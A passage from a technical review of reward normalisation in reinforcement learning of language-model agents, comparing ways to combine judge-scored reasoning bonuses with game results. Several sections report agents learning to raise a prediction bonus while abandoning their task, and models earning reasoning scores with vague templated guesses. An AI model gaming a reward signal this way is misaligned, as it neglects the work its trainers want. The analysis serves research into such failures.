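| No bonus, centring only | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Bonus, with scaling, failed groups left out | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Random bonus, with scaling | 23.4% | not tested |

Removing the division by the standard deviation was enough to prevent the collapse, but the model still did at least as well without the bonus. Leaving out the groups with no successes also prevented the collapse, but discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step.

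The last row is the closest Wang comes to testing a noisy judge. The bonus in that row varied as much as the real one, but the agent could not raise it. Performance fell by half, but not to zero. Amplified noise can therefore do serious harm on its own, but a complete collapse seems to require a signal that the model can learn to raise while neglecting the task. Reasoning scores could be such a signal if models learn to raise them with vague guesses.

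Larger groups did not prevent the collapse. Success reached zero at step 135 with groups of 8 and at step 80 with groups of 16. The outcome depended on which standard deviation the trainer used. GiGPO, which divides by the standard deviation within small groups of matching states, also collapsed. PPO did not collapse, and neither did a method that subtracts the mean of the other samples without dividing. REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, did not collapse either, and reached 48.4% success with the bonus and 55.2% without. A batch usually contains some successes, so its standard deviation remains large even when one group has none.

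This can happen even when a group does not fail completely, if its task scores vary little compared with the bonus. WebShop's graded scores rarely tie, yet success fell from 60.4% to 1.0% in a small shop and from 29.2% to 0.5% in a large one. Centring without dividing by the standard deviation brought success in the small shop back to 59.4%. In HiddenRule-Gym, the smallest model barely beat random play even without a bonus, so it had no success to lose.

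Once a model had collapsed, removing the scaling no longer helped. Wang resumed one collapsed run with centring alone, and it scored zero at all eleven checks over the next 50 steps. Because every attempt failed and every prediction was right, the rewards hardly differed and the model had almost nothing to learn from.

Most of these variants had only one run each, at a quarter of the usual training budget, and all the comparisons use Qwen3 models. The difference between 0.7% and 52.9% is too large for these limitations to matter much, but the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

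### Did the predictions teach the agent anything?

In another set of runs, Wang kept the predictions out of the reward and trained the model directly to write the correct ones, as an extra objective. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 68.6% over 140 games, compared with 42.9% without this objective. But it reached 81.4% when Wang shuffled the correct predictions so that they no longer matched their situations, and 87.1% with random words in the same format. Training twice on each batch without the extra objective gave only 48.6%. The gain evidently came from the extra objective itself, whatever text it used, and not from learning how the environment works.

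These placebos matter for reasoning scores too. If a model improves after a trainer adds a score for its reasoning, the content of the score may not be the cause. Shuffling the judge's scores among turns would be an easy way to test this in *Strat-Reasoner*, but He and colleagues do not report such a test.

The extra objective could itself make training unstable. With correct predictions and the 8-billion-parameter model, one of three runs reached 85.0% and the other two collapsed to zero. The predictions were not part of the reward in these runs, so scaling could not have amplified them. A collapse with correct predictions therefore does not prove that normalisation caused it.

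### When most of the spread is noise

Rule-checked predictions at least measure what they claim to. A judge's score also contains error, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain how scaling magnifies it. They write the score of response $i$ as $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is its real quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The variance within a group is then roughly

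$$\sigma_r^2 \approx \text{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

and scaling brings this total to 1 in every group, however much of it is noise.

Suppose the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. Noise then makes up about 6% of the score variance in a group whose real quality has a standard deviation of 0.2, but 86% in a group where that figure is 0.02. With centring alone, the second group's updates would be about a quarter as large as the first's, because its scores vary less. Scaling removes this protection against noise by giving both groups updates of the same typical size.

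Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model scoring eight responses to each. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on the AlpacaEval benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing prompts. It also improved the AlpacaEval results of the two variants that rewarded diversity, although one of them lost about a point on creative writing. On mathematics, where rewards were exactly right or wrong, dividing made little difference. These results match the argument's prediction, but Li and colleagues did not measure the reward model's noise, and chat differs from mathematics in many other ways.

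Exact rewards can also cause instability if nearly all of them are the same. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from *SPIRAL*'s, compared common training techniques in *Part I*. They trained Qwen3 base models on easy and hard mathematics problems. On the easy problems, the models soon got almost everything right, so the standard deviation of the rewards shrank. Training was steadier and the models were more accurate without dividing by it. On the hard problems, the rewards stayed spread out, and training worked about equally well with or without the division.

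Liu and colleagues also compared two ways to scale rewards after subtracting the group mean. For models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch worked better than dividing by each group's own. They explain that the batch has the larger standard deviation, which makes the updates smaller. With right-or-wrong rewards, the batch's standard deviation isn't always larger. If 98% of the answers in a batch are right, and one group has seven right answers and one wrong, the wrong answer gets an advantage of -2.65 using the group's standard deviation and -6.25 using the batch's. Most groups in such a batch contain no errors, so the standard deviation of the batch is smaller than that of the few groups with both right and wrong answers.

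The explanation is more plausible for reasoning scores, because almost every group has some spread. If the scores in a batch have a standard deviation of 0.2, batch-wide scaling turns the pair 0.90 and 0.85 into ±0.125 and the pair 1.0 and 0.0 into ±2.5. At a weight of 0.2, these add ±0.025 and ±0.5 to the hybrid advantage. The larger gap would count twenty times as much as the smaller one, whereas *Strat-Reasoner* treats the two alike.

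### Low variance without scaling

Groups with little variance can also hurt training when the trainer does not scale them. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2* (a separate team from the *Dark Room* study), consider the gradient from the attempts at one prompt $x$, with advantages that are centred only. They show that

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le C\,\sqrt{\text{Var}(R \mid x)}$$

where $R$ is the reward of an attempt and $C$ depends on the size of the log-probability gradients. If the rewards hardly differ, the task contributes little to the update. Most trainers also add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, a bonus for varied output, or both. These terms do not depend on the reward, so they dominate when the task gradient is weak.

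In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by the variance of their rewards. Task gradients grew steadily with variance, while gradients from the penalty and the bonus stayed flat. But even prompts with almost no variance produced sizeable task gradients, which carried hardly any useful signal. Scaling makes such gradients more likely because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it from the bound, so a group with tiny differences in reward can contribute as much as any other.

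Their remedy is to rank prompts by reward variance and train only on the top ones that together account for 90% of the total. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the peak success rate on the box puzzle Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. With GRPO, the average rose by 3.7 points, although performance on Frozen Lake fell by 3 points. PPO does not divide by a group's standard deviation, so its large improvement suggests that filtering does more than repair the effects of that division.

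High variance can also come from noise rather than a useful signal. When Wang and colleagues made the moves in Frozen Lake more random, filtering stopped helping once the randomness reached about 80%, because luck then caused most of the variance in reward. A filter based on reasoning scores would have the same weakness if the judge scored inconsistently.

### The case for scaling

If scaling were always harmful, GRPO would not have become so popular. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that it gives each question a suitable step size. Suppose rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$. The standard deviation of the reward is $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. If $J_i$ is the expected reward, the average GRPO update for that question is

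$$\frac{\nabla J_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A good step size depends on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Long steps overshoot where the curvature is high. Ge and colleagues prove that in their model the curvature is at most $4X^2\sigma_i^2$, where $X$ bounds the size of the features that describe the answers. Steps can therefore be longer for a question with a small $\sigma_i$, and dividing by $\sigma_i$ lengthens them.

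Their main theorem compares how fast training settles with and without scaling. After $T$ steps, the smallest expected squared gradient for a question is at most

$$\frac{B_i}{T}\ \text{ without scaling}, \qquad \frac{B_i}{T}\cdot\frac{5}{2}\,\bar{\sigma}_i\ \text{ with scaling}$$

where $B_i$ is the same constant in both cases and $\bar{\sigma}_i$ is the average over training of $\sigma_i$, or of an upper bound on it. The scaled bound is lower whenever this average is less than 0.4. For right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation can never exceed 0.5, and it equals 0.4 at success rates of 20% and 80%. Scaling should therefore help most on questions the model usually gets right or usually gets wrong.

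The proof requires strong assumptions. Each question has exactly one correct answer, the model is simple, with fixed features, and the trainer knows the gradients and standard deviations exactly. Training on one question must also leave all the others unaffected. Ge and colleagues checked this last assumption in practice and found that it held roughly at the start of training but not at the end. They therefore propose a variant that picks questions in proportion to $\sigma_i$ and prove a convergence bound for it that allows questions to interfere with each other. In both cases they compare upper bounds, which shows only that scaling could be faster.

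Their experiments give moderate support. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and compared group scaling, batch-wide scaling and centring alone. The methods did equally well for the first 100 steps. By step 300, group scaling led centring by about 3 percentage points on the easier problems and 7 on the harder ones, and it kept a smaller lead until step 500. The methods finished in the same order in a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems. When that model trained on problems it could already mostly solve, the three methods performed indistinguishably over three runs.

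*RAGEN-2* contains another result in favour of scaling. GRPO reached a success rate of 70.9% on Frozen Lake, compared with 23.2% for Dr. GRPO, a version without the scaling. On the other three tasks, their success rates differed by less than a percentage point. Dr. GRPO also changes how the length of a response affects its update, so the scaling may not explain the whole difference.

The experiments by Ge and colleagues conflict with those in *Part I*, although both used school mathematics for training. Ge and colleagues found group scaling best, while *Part I* reports better results with the batch-wide standard deviation or, on easy problems, with no scaling. The two teams used different models, and a stronger model starts getting nearly every answer right much earlier in training. This could explain the disagreement, but neither team tested the other's set-up.

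### Warning signs during training

Wang looked for a rule that could predict a collapse early enough to stop it. The rule raises an alarm once the entropy of the model's output (a measure of how varied it is) has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 0.95, and episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and then tested the rule on fourteen others. It predicted all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, and raised one false alarm in the eleven healthy runs. Several more runs collapsed later, but Wang did not test the rule on them.

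Low entropy alone would have been an unreliable sign of instability, because a model's outputs also become less varied when it finds a good strategy. In one healthy run, entropy fell to 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%.

High entropy can be just as misleading. A model might phrase its reasoning differently every time yet say much the same thing about every position, such as "I should block my opponent and build my own line". In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues call this template collapse. To detect it, they calculate how likely the model would have been to write each trace given each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the prompt, a trace's own prompt should usually give it the highest probability. If the reasoning is a template, this will happen no more often than chance, which is 1 time in 64 for a batch of 64 prompts.

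This measure fell before task performance did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, its best version had a rank correlation of 0.39 with task success, compared with about -0.1 for entropy. A correlation of 0.39 is too weak by itself to justify stopping a run. Traces also became shorter in all eight environments where length was tracked, but shorter reasoning can be a sign of efficiency too.

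Some of these signs would need changing for board games. A game of Tic-Tac-Toe cannot last more than nine moves, so its length is a poor sign of collapse. A better equivalent of Wang's rule would be to check whether reasoning scores approach their maximum while returns stop rising. The template test needs no changes and could show whether players in *Strat-Reasoner* make the same vague guesses in every position.

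### Why small differences are safe in one case and dangerous in the other

Wang disagrees with Ge and colleagues about the effect of dividing by a small standard deviation, but both can be right because the gradient can shrink at different rates as the standard deviation falls. In the model used by Ge and colleagues, the gradient for a question is at most $2X\sigma_i^2$. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ leaves at most $2X\sigma_i$, which still shrinks to zero as the standard deviation does. For rewards in general, the bound in *RAGEN-2* guarantees only that the gradient is at most $C\sigma$. Dividing by $\sigma$ leaves a bound of $C$, so the update need not shrink.

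The difference arises because a small standard deviation means different things for the two kinds of reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, it means that the language model almost always succeeds or almost always fails, and in their analysis the gradient has then nearly vanished. With graded scores, the traces can still vary widely while all their scores lie between 0.79 and 0.81. The language model can then still change a lot, and dividing by the standard deviation produces a full-sized update from a score difference of 0.02.

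Dividing by the standard deviation is most defensible when rewards are exact, come from the task itself and vary because some questions are harder than others. It becomes risky when most of the spread in rewards within a group comes from a noisy judge or from a bonus that matters less than the task. If the model can earn that bonus without doing the task, it may stop doing the task.

He and colleagues have both kinds of signal but scale only the judge's scores, where the case for scaling is weaker. The weight of 0.2 and the limit of 0.71 make a collapse like Wang's less likely, because the scores can never outweigh a return advantage of normal size. But if every Tic-Tac-Toe game in a batch ends the same way, the reasoning term determines almost the whole update. This may be harmless if the judge ranks traces well. Training did not collapse with a variant of Wang's bonus that was also normalised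 separately and capped at 0.1, but two runs with it finished at 27.9% and 32.1%, below the 42.9% and 40.7% of the matching runs without a bonus.

A trainer could easily measure the judge's noise by rewording the same guesses slightly and having the judge score them again. If the scores vary about as much as they usually differ between two traces at one turn, *Strat-Reasoner* is ranking the traces in many of its pairs almost at random. Scaling over the batch would at least keep those pairs from counting as much as the clear ones.

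## How do reasoning scores interact with the result of the game?

A player can reason well and lose, or win with a careless move that the opponent fails to punish. In both cases, the reasoning score and the result push the training update in opposite directions, and the rule for combining them determines which has more effect.

Suppose a model plays four games from the same side, one for each combination of result and reasoning. A win scores +1 and a loss -1, and the judge gives good reasoning a 1 and bad reasoning a 0. The table shows several rules applied to these games. Rules that need a weight on reasoning use 0.2, and standard deviations are calculated by dividing by the number of games.

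| Rule | Won, reasoned well | Won, reasoned badly | Lost, reasoned well | Lost, reasoned badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 1.00 | 1.00 | -1.00 | -1.00 |
| Add, then normalise | 1.09 | 0.90 | -0.90 | -1.09 |
| Normalise separately, then add | 1.20 | 0.80 | -0.80 | -1.20 |
| Score plus result minus 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | -1.00 |
| Multiply | 1.00 | 0.00 | -1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pay for reasoning only after a win | 1.35 | 0.88 | -1.12 | -1.12 |
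| Use the judge only for ties: mixed results | 1.00 | 1.00 | -1.00 | -1.00 |
| Use the judge only for ties: all won or all lost | 1.00 | -1.00 | 1.00 | -1.00 |

"Score plus result minus 1" counts a loss as 0 and gives rewards for single steps, so the trainer still has to compute advantages from them. The last row assumes a group in which every game ended the same way and half the traces were good. He et al. normalise the scores but only centre the returns. In this example, normalising both would give the same numbers, because the returns already have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

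### Adding before or after normalising

The simplest method adds the reasoning score to the reward and normalises the total. If every game in the group ends the same way, the score alone determines the advantage, whatever its weight, which is why Wang's agents abandoned their tasks.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which is unconnected with *SPIRAL* or *Part I*, shows that this method also loses information when the totals differ. In its example, a model writes two outputs, and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. Totals of 0 and 1 normalise to -0.71 and +0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 normalise to the same values, although the better output earned both rewards. The paper's method, also called GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them. Totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.41. A last step normalises the sums over the whole batch,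 so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

The example Liu and colleagues give does not support their further claim that GDPO recovers differences that vanish when all the totals are equal. Three outputs score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, so every total is 1. Normalised separately, the first reward becomes 0.58, 0.58 and -1.15, and the second becomes -0.58, -0.58 and 1.15. The sum is zero for every output, as it was under GRPO. The same happens with two games if one is a badly reasoned win, the other is a well-reasoned loss and both signals have equal weight. Normalisation can't determine which game is better, so the developer has to choose unequal weights.

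Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model has to call the right functions in the right format. These are averages over five runs:

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GRPO without scaling | 29.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

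The gains from GDPO are small but appear on both measures and with both models. The 0% is more surprising, and Liu and colleagues attribute it to instability, but the sizes of the rewards suggest another explanation. Correctness ranged from -3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1. When the outputs in a group were equally correct and differed only in format, scaling turned that small difference into a full-sized update. Without scaling, such a group had little effect compared with groups whose correctness scores differed by several points. If this is right, scaling helped here through the same mechanism that ruined Wang's agents, and amplifying a minor reward did no harm because correct format was worth learning for its own sake.

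None of these tasks is a game. GDPO's advantage was also less consistent on mathematics, where the second reward was for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model was slightly more accurate with GRPO on two of five benchmarks.

### Tying the score to the result

A reasoning score does less damage if it cannot turn a failure into a success. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, build this into a rule they call ReNorm. They train agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A judge gives each step a score between 0 and 1, based for example on whether the search query was sensible, and the step's reward is

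$$r_t = \text{score}_t + \text{result} - 1$$

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Steps in a failed attempt therefore get between -1 and 0, and steps in a successful one between 0 and 1. Despite its name, the rule only centres. It subtracts an assumed mean of ½ from each signal and divides by nothing. In Xu and colleagues' data, the average step score was 0.65, and their 3-billion-parameter model ended up answering 37.5% of questions correctly. Neither is close to ½, but the two add up to 1.03, so the errors almost cancel.

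Failed attempts can still produce positive advantages. Xu and colleagues train with PPO, which uses a second network to predict the return. The advantage is the actual return minus this prediction, so a step with a reward of -0.2 has a positive advantage if the network predicted -0.5.

The table gives the average share of right answers on three sets of questions for several ways of using the same judge. It also includes a method trained on results alone, for reference.

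| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Results only (Search-R1) | 42.9% |
| Raw step scores | 38.4% |
| Step scores rescaled to match the range of the result | 43.6% |
| Sum of step scores added to the final reward | 44.6% |
| ReNorm | 49.1% |

This is further evidence against raw scores, though most of the shortfall comes from one question set, PopQA, where raw scores reached 24.0% and rescaled scores 38.4%. The two performed about equally well on the other two sets. Raw scores also have a disadvantage here that they lack in *Strat-Reasoner*. The search agent's return adds up its step rewards, so every extra search earns some reward, up to the limit of two or three turns. Subtracting 1 removes much of that incentive. But ReNorm also copies the result into every step, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this change from that of the centring.

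The judge was weak, with an accuracy of 61% on a benchmark in which about half the examples were good. It still helped, which suggests that tying its scores to the result of the game limits the harm from its mistakes.

*AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) goes further and shows the judge the final score before it assesses the steps. The judge labels each step GOOD (+1) or BAD (-1). After a success, any step that contributed is GOOD and any irrelevant step is BAD. After a failure, a step is GOOD only if it corrected or reduced an error. This brings back much of the credit problem. If a player makes five sound moves and then blunders on turn 6, the judge has no reason under these instructions to label any of the five GOOD, because none of them corrected an error.

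Zhai and colleagues standardise the labels and the results separately. For the labels, they take the average label of each attempt and compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these averages, so that long attempts don't dominate. They multiply the standardised labels by a weight $\alpha$, add the standardised result at the last step, and sum from each step to the end. For an attempt with $T$ steps and an average label of $\bar{r}$, the labels contribute this much to the advantage of the first step:

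$$\alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma} = \alpha\, T\, \frac{\bar{r} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The last fraction is typically about 1 in size, and so is the standardised result. At the first step, the labels therefore count about $\alpha T$ times as much as the result. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the two count equally in a ten-step task, but the labels count five times as much in a fifty-step task. Normalising makes the two signals equal in size, but the trainer then adds up the labels over the steps, so their weight grows with the length of the task.

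### Multiplying, and what happens to a lost game

In *STRATAGEM*, Feng and colleagues multiply the advantage from the game by their score for abstract reasoning, $\varphi$, and add their score for how the reasoning develops, $\psi$:

$$A = A_{\text{game}} \cdot \varphi + \beta\, \psi$$

Feng and colleagues intend the multiplication to reinforce games with abstract reasoning and reduce the influence of the rest. This works for wins, but a lost game has a negative advantage, say -1. A loss with fully abstract reasoning ($\varphi = 1$) keeps the full penalty, while one with entirely game-specific reasoning ($\varphi = 0$) gets none. The added term does not reverse this. With $\beta = 0.2$, the well-reasoned loss gets at best -0.8, while the badly reasoned one gets at worst -0.2. Feng and colleagues do not discuss lost games.

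Whether this is a mistake depends on what the coefficient should do. If the model reasons in a certain style with the same $\varphi$ in every game, the average advantage of those games is $\varphi$ times what it would have been without the coefficient. If the style wins exactly as often as expected, that average is zero for any $\varphi$. Multiplication therefore makes the model learn faster from games in which it reasoned abstractly, whether it won or lost, but doesn't reward abstraction itself. For example, if two styles each win 40% of games where 50% is normal, the average advantage is -0.2 for the style with $\varphi = 1$ and -0.1 for the style with $\varphi = 0.5$, so training discourages the more abstract style twice as strongly.

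In practice abstraction increased during training, with the average $\varphi$ rising to between 0.7 and 0.8. Human raters gave the traces of a model trained with the coefficient alone 3.82 out of 5 for abstraction, compared with 3.24 for *SPIRAL*, which trains on results only. That model also averaged 44.9% across nine benchmarks of mathematics, general reasoning and programming, against 41.9% for *SPIRAL*. Perhaps abstract reasoning won more often, in which case the formula would favour it. Varying the size of the updates may also have helped regardless of what the coefficient measured. Shuffling the coefficients among the games would test this, but Feng and colleagues report no such run.

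A simple fix would be to multiply negative advantages by $1 - \varphi$ instead. A well-reasoned loss would then get $0$, and a badly reasoned loss would get $-1$. This would reward abstraction directly, but the model would learn nothing from a losing move if its argument for the move was abstract enough.

### Paying for reasoning only after success

Liu and colleagues recommend a stricter rule when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. The model gets the easy reward only if it has also earned the hard one. They tested this on mathematics, where keeping an answer short is easier than getting it right. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Only at 0.25 did the lower weight have a clear effect. Making the length reward conditional on a right answer changed the behaviour much more, as these results for a 7-billion-parameter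 model on AIME, a mathematics competition, show:

| Training | Right answers | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if right | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if right | 57.7% | 12.3% |

When the length reward always applied, the model lost some accuracy in getting under the limit. When the reward was conditional, the model kept more of its accuracy but wrote long answers more often. It improved on the untrained model only when training combined the conditional reward with separate normalisation.

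Reasoning scores could have the same problem, since it is easier to guess vaguely that the opponent wants to block a line than to win. Rewarding reasoning only after a win would stop a model from collecting good scores in games it loses. It would also have removed the incentive that led Wang's agents to sit still, because an agent that never completes its task would get no bonus.

However, this rule removes the reasoning scores where they could be most useful. A beginner model that loses all its games gets no reasoning scores, so it has nothing to learn from until it wins a game by luck. In the table of four cases, the well-reasoned loss and the badly reasoned loss both get -1.12. The threshold for success also has to suit the game. Competent players always draw at Tic-Tac-Toe, so the rule would have to count a draw as a success.

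### Using the judge only when results tie

*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou et al.) uses the judge only for groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong, and trains on the results for every other group. Each group uses only one of the two signals, so the method doesn't need a weight to combine them.

Their experiment varied where they used the judge and how it worked. The table gives averages over six mathematics, science and programming benchmarks.

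| | Separate marks | Full tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Judge used for every group | 47.3 | 51.6 |
| Judge used only for ties | 51.3 | 53.5 |

Training on results alone gave a score of 46.3. Restricting the judge to ties added 4.0 points when it marked each trace separately and 1.9 when it compared traces in pairs. Separate marking, the worse method, may have gained more because exact results protect the model from the judge's errors. The restriction also saved money, because only about 45% of groups were ties and needed judging.

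These figures don't show how much a judge of ordinary ability would add. The main judge was about 85 times as large as the 8-billion-parameter model in training, so the model may have gained from the judge's greater knowledge of mathematics. Training with either of two smaller judges also beat training on results alone, but even these judges had more than 100 billion parameters. The comparison does favour training on results alone in one respect, because that method replaced tied groups with new ones and so generated 908 answers per training step, compared with about 460 for the versions with tournaments and 660 to 712 for those with separate marks.

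In a game, this rule could make training depend more and more on the judge. When two players approach perfect play at Tic-Tac-Toe, nearly every game is a draw, so nearly every group is a tie. Zhou and colleagues normalise the judge's rewards in the same way as the results, so the judge's scores still produce full-size updates in a tied group. In *Strat-Reasoner*, the reasoning term can add or subtract only 0.14. In a group of lost games, the best-argued loss gets a positive advantage. This advantage applies to every token of the output, so training also reinforces the moves that lost.

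### Why a fixed weight does not fix the balance

He et al. keep the weight on the reasoning score at 0.2 throughout training. But the return advantage shrinks as the player improves, so the reasoning score gains relative influence.

Suppose an agent wins 95% of its Tic-Tac-Toe games and draws the rest. Its average return is 0.95, so every turn in a won game has a return advantage of +0.05. The reasoning term is +0.14 for the better of two traces and -0.14 for the other. The totals for a win are therefore +0.19 and -0.09, and the reasoning score alone decides whether training makes the output more likely. This begins once the agent wins more than 86% of its games. (These figures use the sample standard deviation. With the other version the reasoning term is 0.2 and the threshold is 80%.)

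At a 95% win rate, the result still matters a great deal, because each turn in a drawn game has a return advantage of -0.95. If all games have the same number of turns, the mean squared return advantage is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$, compared with 0.02 for the reasoning term. The results therefore still contribute more to the overall size of the updates, but most of their contribution comes from a few draws. Above a 98% win rate, the reasoning term is larger on this measure too.

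Dividing the returns by their standard deviation, as GDPO would, raises the advantage of a win at a 95% win rate from 0.05 to 0.23, enough to outweigh a poor reasoning score. The reasoning score would then decide the sign of the combined advantage only above a win rate of 98%. But the advantage of a draw becomes -4.36, so a few unlucky draws could dominate the batch.

Return scales also differ between games. Returns range from -1 to +1 in Tic-Tac-Toe, from -2 to +2 in a hand of Kuhn poker, and from 0 to 4 in Mini Hanabi. Doubling the stakes in poker would leave the best strategy unchanged but halve the influence of the reasoning score. The penalty of -10 for an invalid move is larger in magnitude than any of these returns, so the reasoning score may have little influence early in training, when invalid moves are likely to be most common.

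Zhai and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight on the judge's labels, to teach sound procedure, and lowering it later. If the weight stays fixed while the return advantage shrinks, the labels' relative influence grows over training instead.

### How sensitive is training to the weight?

Both game-playing methods have published tests of their weights. He and colleagues tried three values in Mini Hanabi:

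| Weight on reasoning | Best return | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.188 | 2.150 |
| 0.2 | 2.384 | 2.367 |
| 0.3 | 2.320 | 1.812 |

They conclude that at 0.3 the model concentrated on matching the opponent's thoughts at the expense of the game. This is consistent with the return, which rose almost as high as at 0.2 and then fell. If so, the reasoning scores should have kept rising while the return fell, and plotting them for the same run would have been a good test. Without that plot or repeated runs, the fall could also be ordinary instability. How much the fall matters in practice depends on which version of the model a developer keeps. The final returns at 0.2 and 0.3 differ by 0.555, but the best returns differ by only 0.064. He and colleagues test their models against a fixed opponent every ten steps and stop when performance falls, which should avoid most of the loss.

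They report no sweep for Tic-Tac-Toe or Kuhn poker. Given the differences in scale, there is little reason to expect the best weight to be the same.

Feng and colleagues varied $\beta$, the weight on how the reasoning develops, but kept the multiplication by $\varphi$. They measured the effect on the nine benchmarks, not on games.

| $\beta$ | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.9 |
| 0.01 | 44.7 |
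| 0.05 | 44.6 |
| 0.10 | 45.7 |
| 0.20 | 47.2 |
| 0.30 | 43.2 |

The best value is again 0.2, but the agreement means little because the two weights multiply scores on different scales. The peak is also less certain than it looks, because most of the gain over $\beta = 0$ comes from three small benchmarks. These contain 100 competition problems in all, and the model with $\beta = 0.20$ solved six more of them than the model with $\beta = 0$. Those six answers account for 1.9 of the 2.3 points by which its average is higher. The drop from 0.20 to 0.30 is broader and affects eight of the nine benchmarks.

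That drop may be caused by an offset like the one that makes raw scores a problem. Feng and colleagues chose a scale from -1 to +1 so that $\psi$ would average about zero, but early in training its average was negative. They do not subtract this average, so at first the added term lowers the advantage of a typical game, and a larger $\beta$ lowers it more.

### Reward shaping, and why its guarantee does not apply

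There is a way to add rewards to a game without changing what the best play is. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that it works for any bonus of a certain form, known as potential-based reward shaping. The designer assigns each position $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and sets the potential to zero when the game is over. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns a bonus of

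$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 in *Strat-Reasoner*. In Tic-Tac-Toe, for example, $\Phi$ could be 0.5 whenever the player has two marks in a line with the third square open. Creating such a line earns 0.5, and the player pays it back when the opponent blocks the line or the game ends.

The proof is short when $\gamma = 1$. Adding up the bonuses from turn $k$ to the end of the game, every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

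$$\big(\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) + \big(\Phi(s_{k+2}) - \Phi(s_{k+1})\big) + \dots + \big(0 - \Phi(s_K)\big) = -\Phi(s_k)$$

With the bonuses, the return from turn $k$ becomes $R_k - \Phi(s_k)$. The position $s_k$ is already fixed when the player chooses its output, so the potential acts as a baseline. It shifts the return of every choice by the same amount and doesn't change which choice is best.

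The reasoning scores in *Strat-Reasoner* do not meet these conditions. Two traces can lead to the same move, and so to the same next position, yet get different scores. No function of the position can produce that difference, because only the move becomes part of the game's history. *Strat-Reasoner* also adds each score to the turn it was given for and does not subtract it later.

One could easily fix the second problem by storing the trace as part of the state, using its score as the potential and subtracting the same amount at the next turn. But the total would then be the same for every trace, so training would not lastingly favour better traces. A reasoning score is supposed to correct false statements even when they don't affect the move, and it can only do this by changing the training objective.

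The important question is therefore how many wins the model might give up for a better score. Suppose that at some turn it writes two kinds of trace, and the first kind always scores higher. With two micro-rollouts, if the samples are of different kinds, the first kind normalises to +0.71 and the second to -0.71, regardless of the size of the gap between their scores. If both are of the same kind, both get 0. On average, the first kind ends up 0.71 ahead, however often the model writes each. At a weight of 0.2, this is worth 0.14. Winning instead of losing is worth 2, so the better score counts as much as 7 percentage points of win probability. If the model trains on both samples, it will learn to prefer the first kind even when traces of that kind win 5 percentage points less often.

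In Kuhn poker, for example, such a score would alter good play. Suppose the first player holds the Jack and the opponent plays optimally. If the first player bluffs by betting, an opponent with the King always calls and one with the Queen calls a third of the time, so predicting a call is right two-thirds of the time. If the first player checks, the King bets and the Queen checks, so any prediction is right only half the time. Both choices lose one chip on average, and good players bluff with at most a third of their Jacks. But a trainer that scored each prediction against the reply to the player's own move would favour bluffing with every Jack, because a bluff makes the opponent easier to predict. Bluffing would lose more chips than checking only once the opponent learned to call more often with the Queen.

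## Do reasoning scores make better players?

As the bluffing example shows, a reasoning score can make a player lose games it would have won, so it is worth using only if its benefits outweigh those losses. He et al. report that their players scored 22.1% higher on average than the model they started from, which matches the mean relative improvement over the fourteen results in their two main tables. But these players also differed from their rivals in ways unrelated to the reasoning score, and only one game has an ablation that removes it.

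### *Strat-Reasoner* and its rivals

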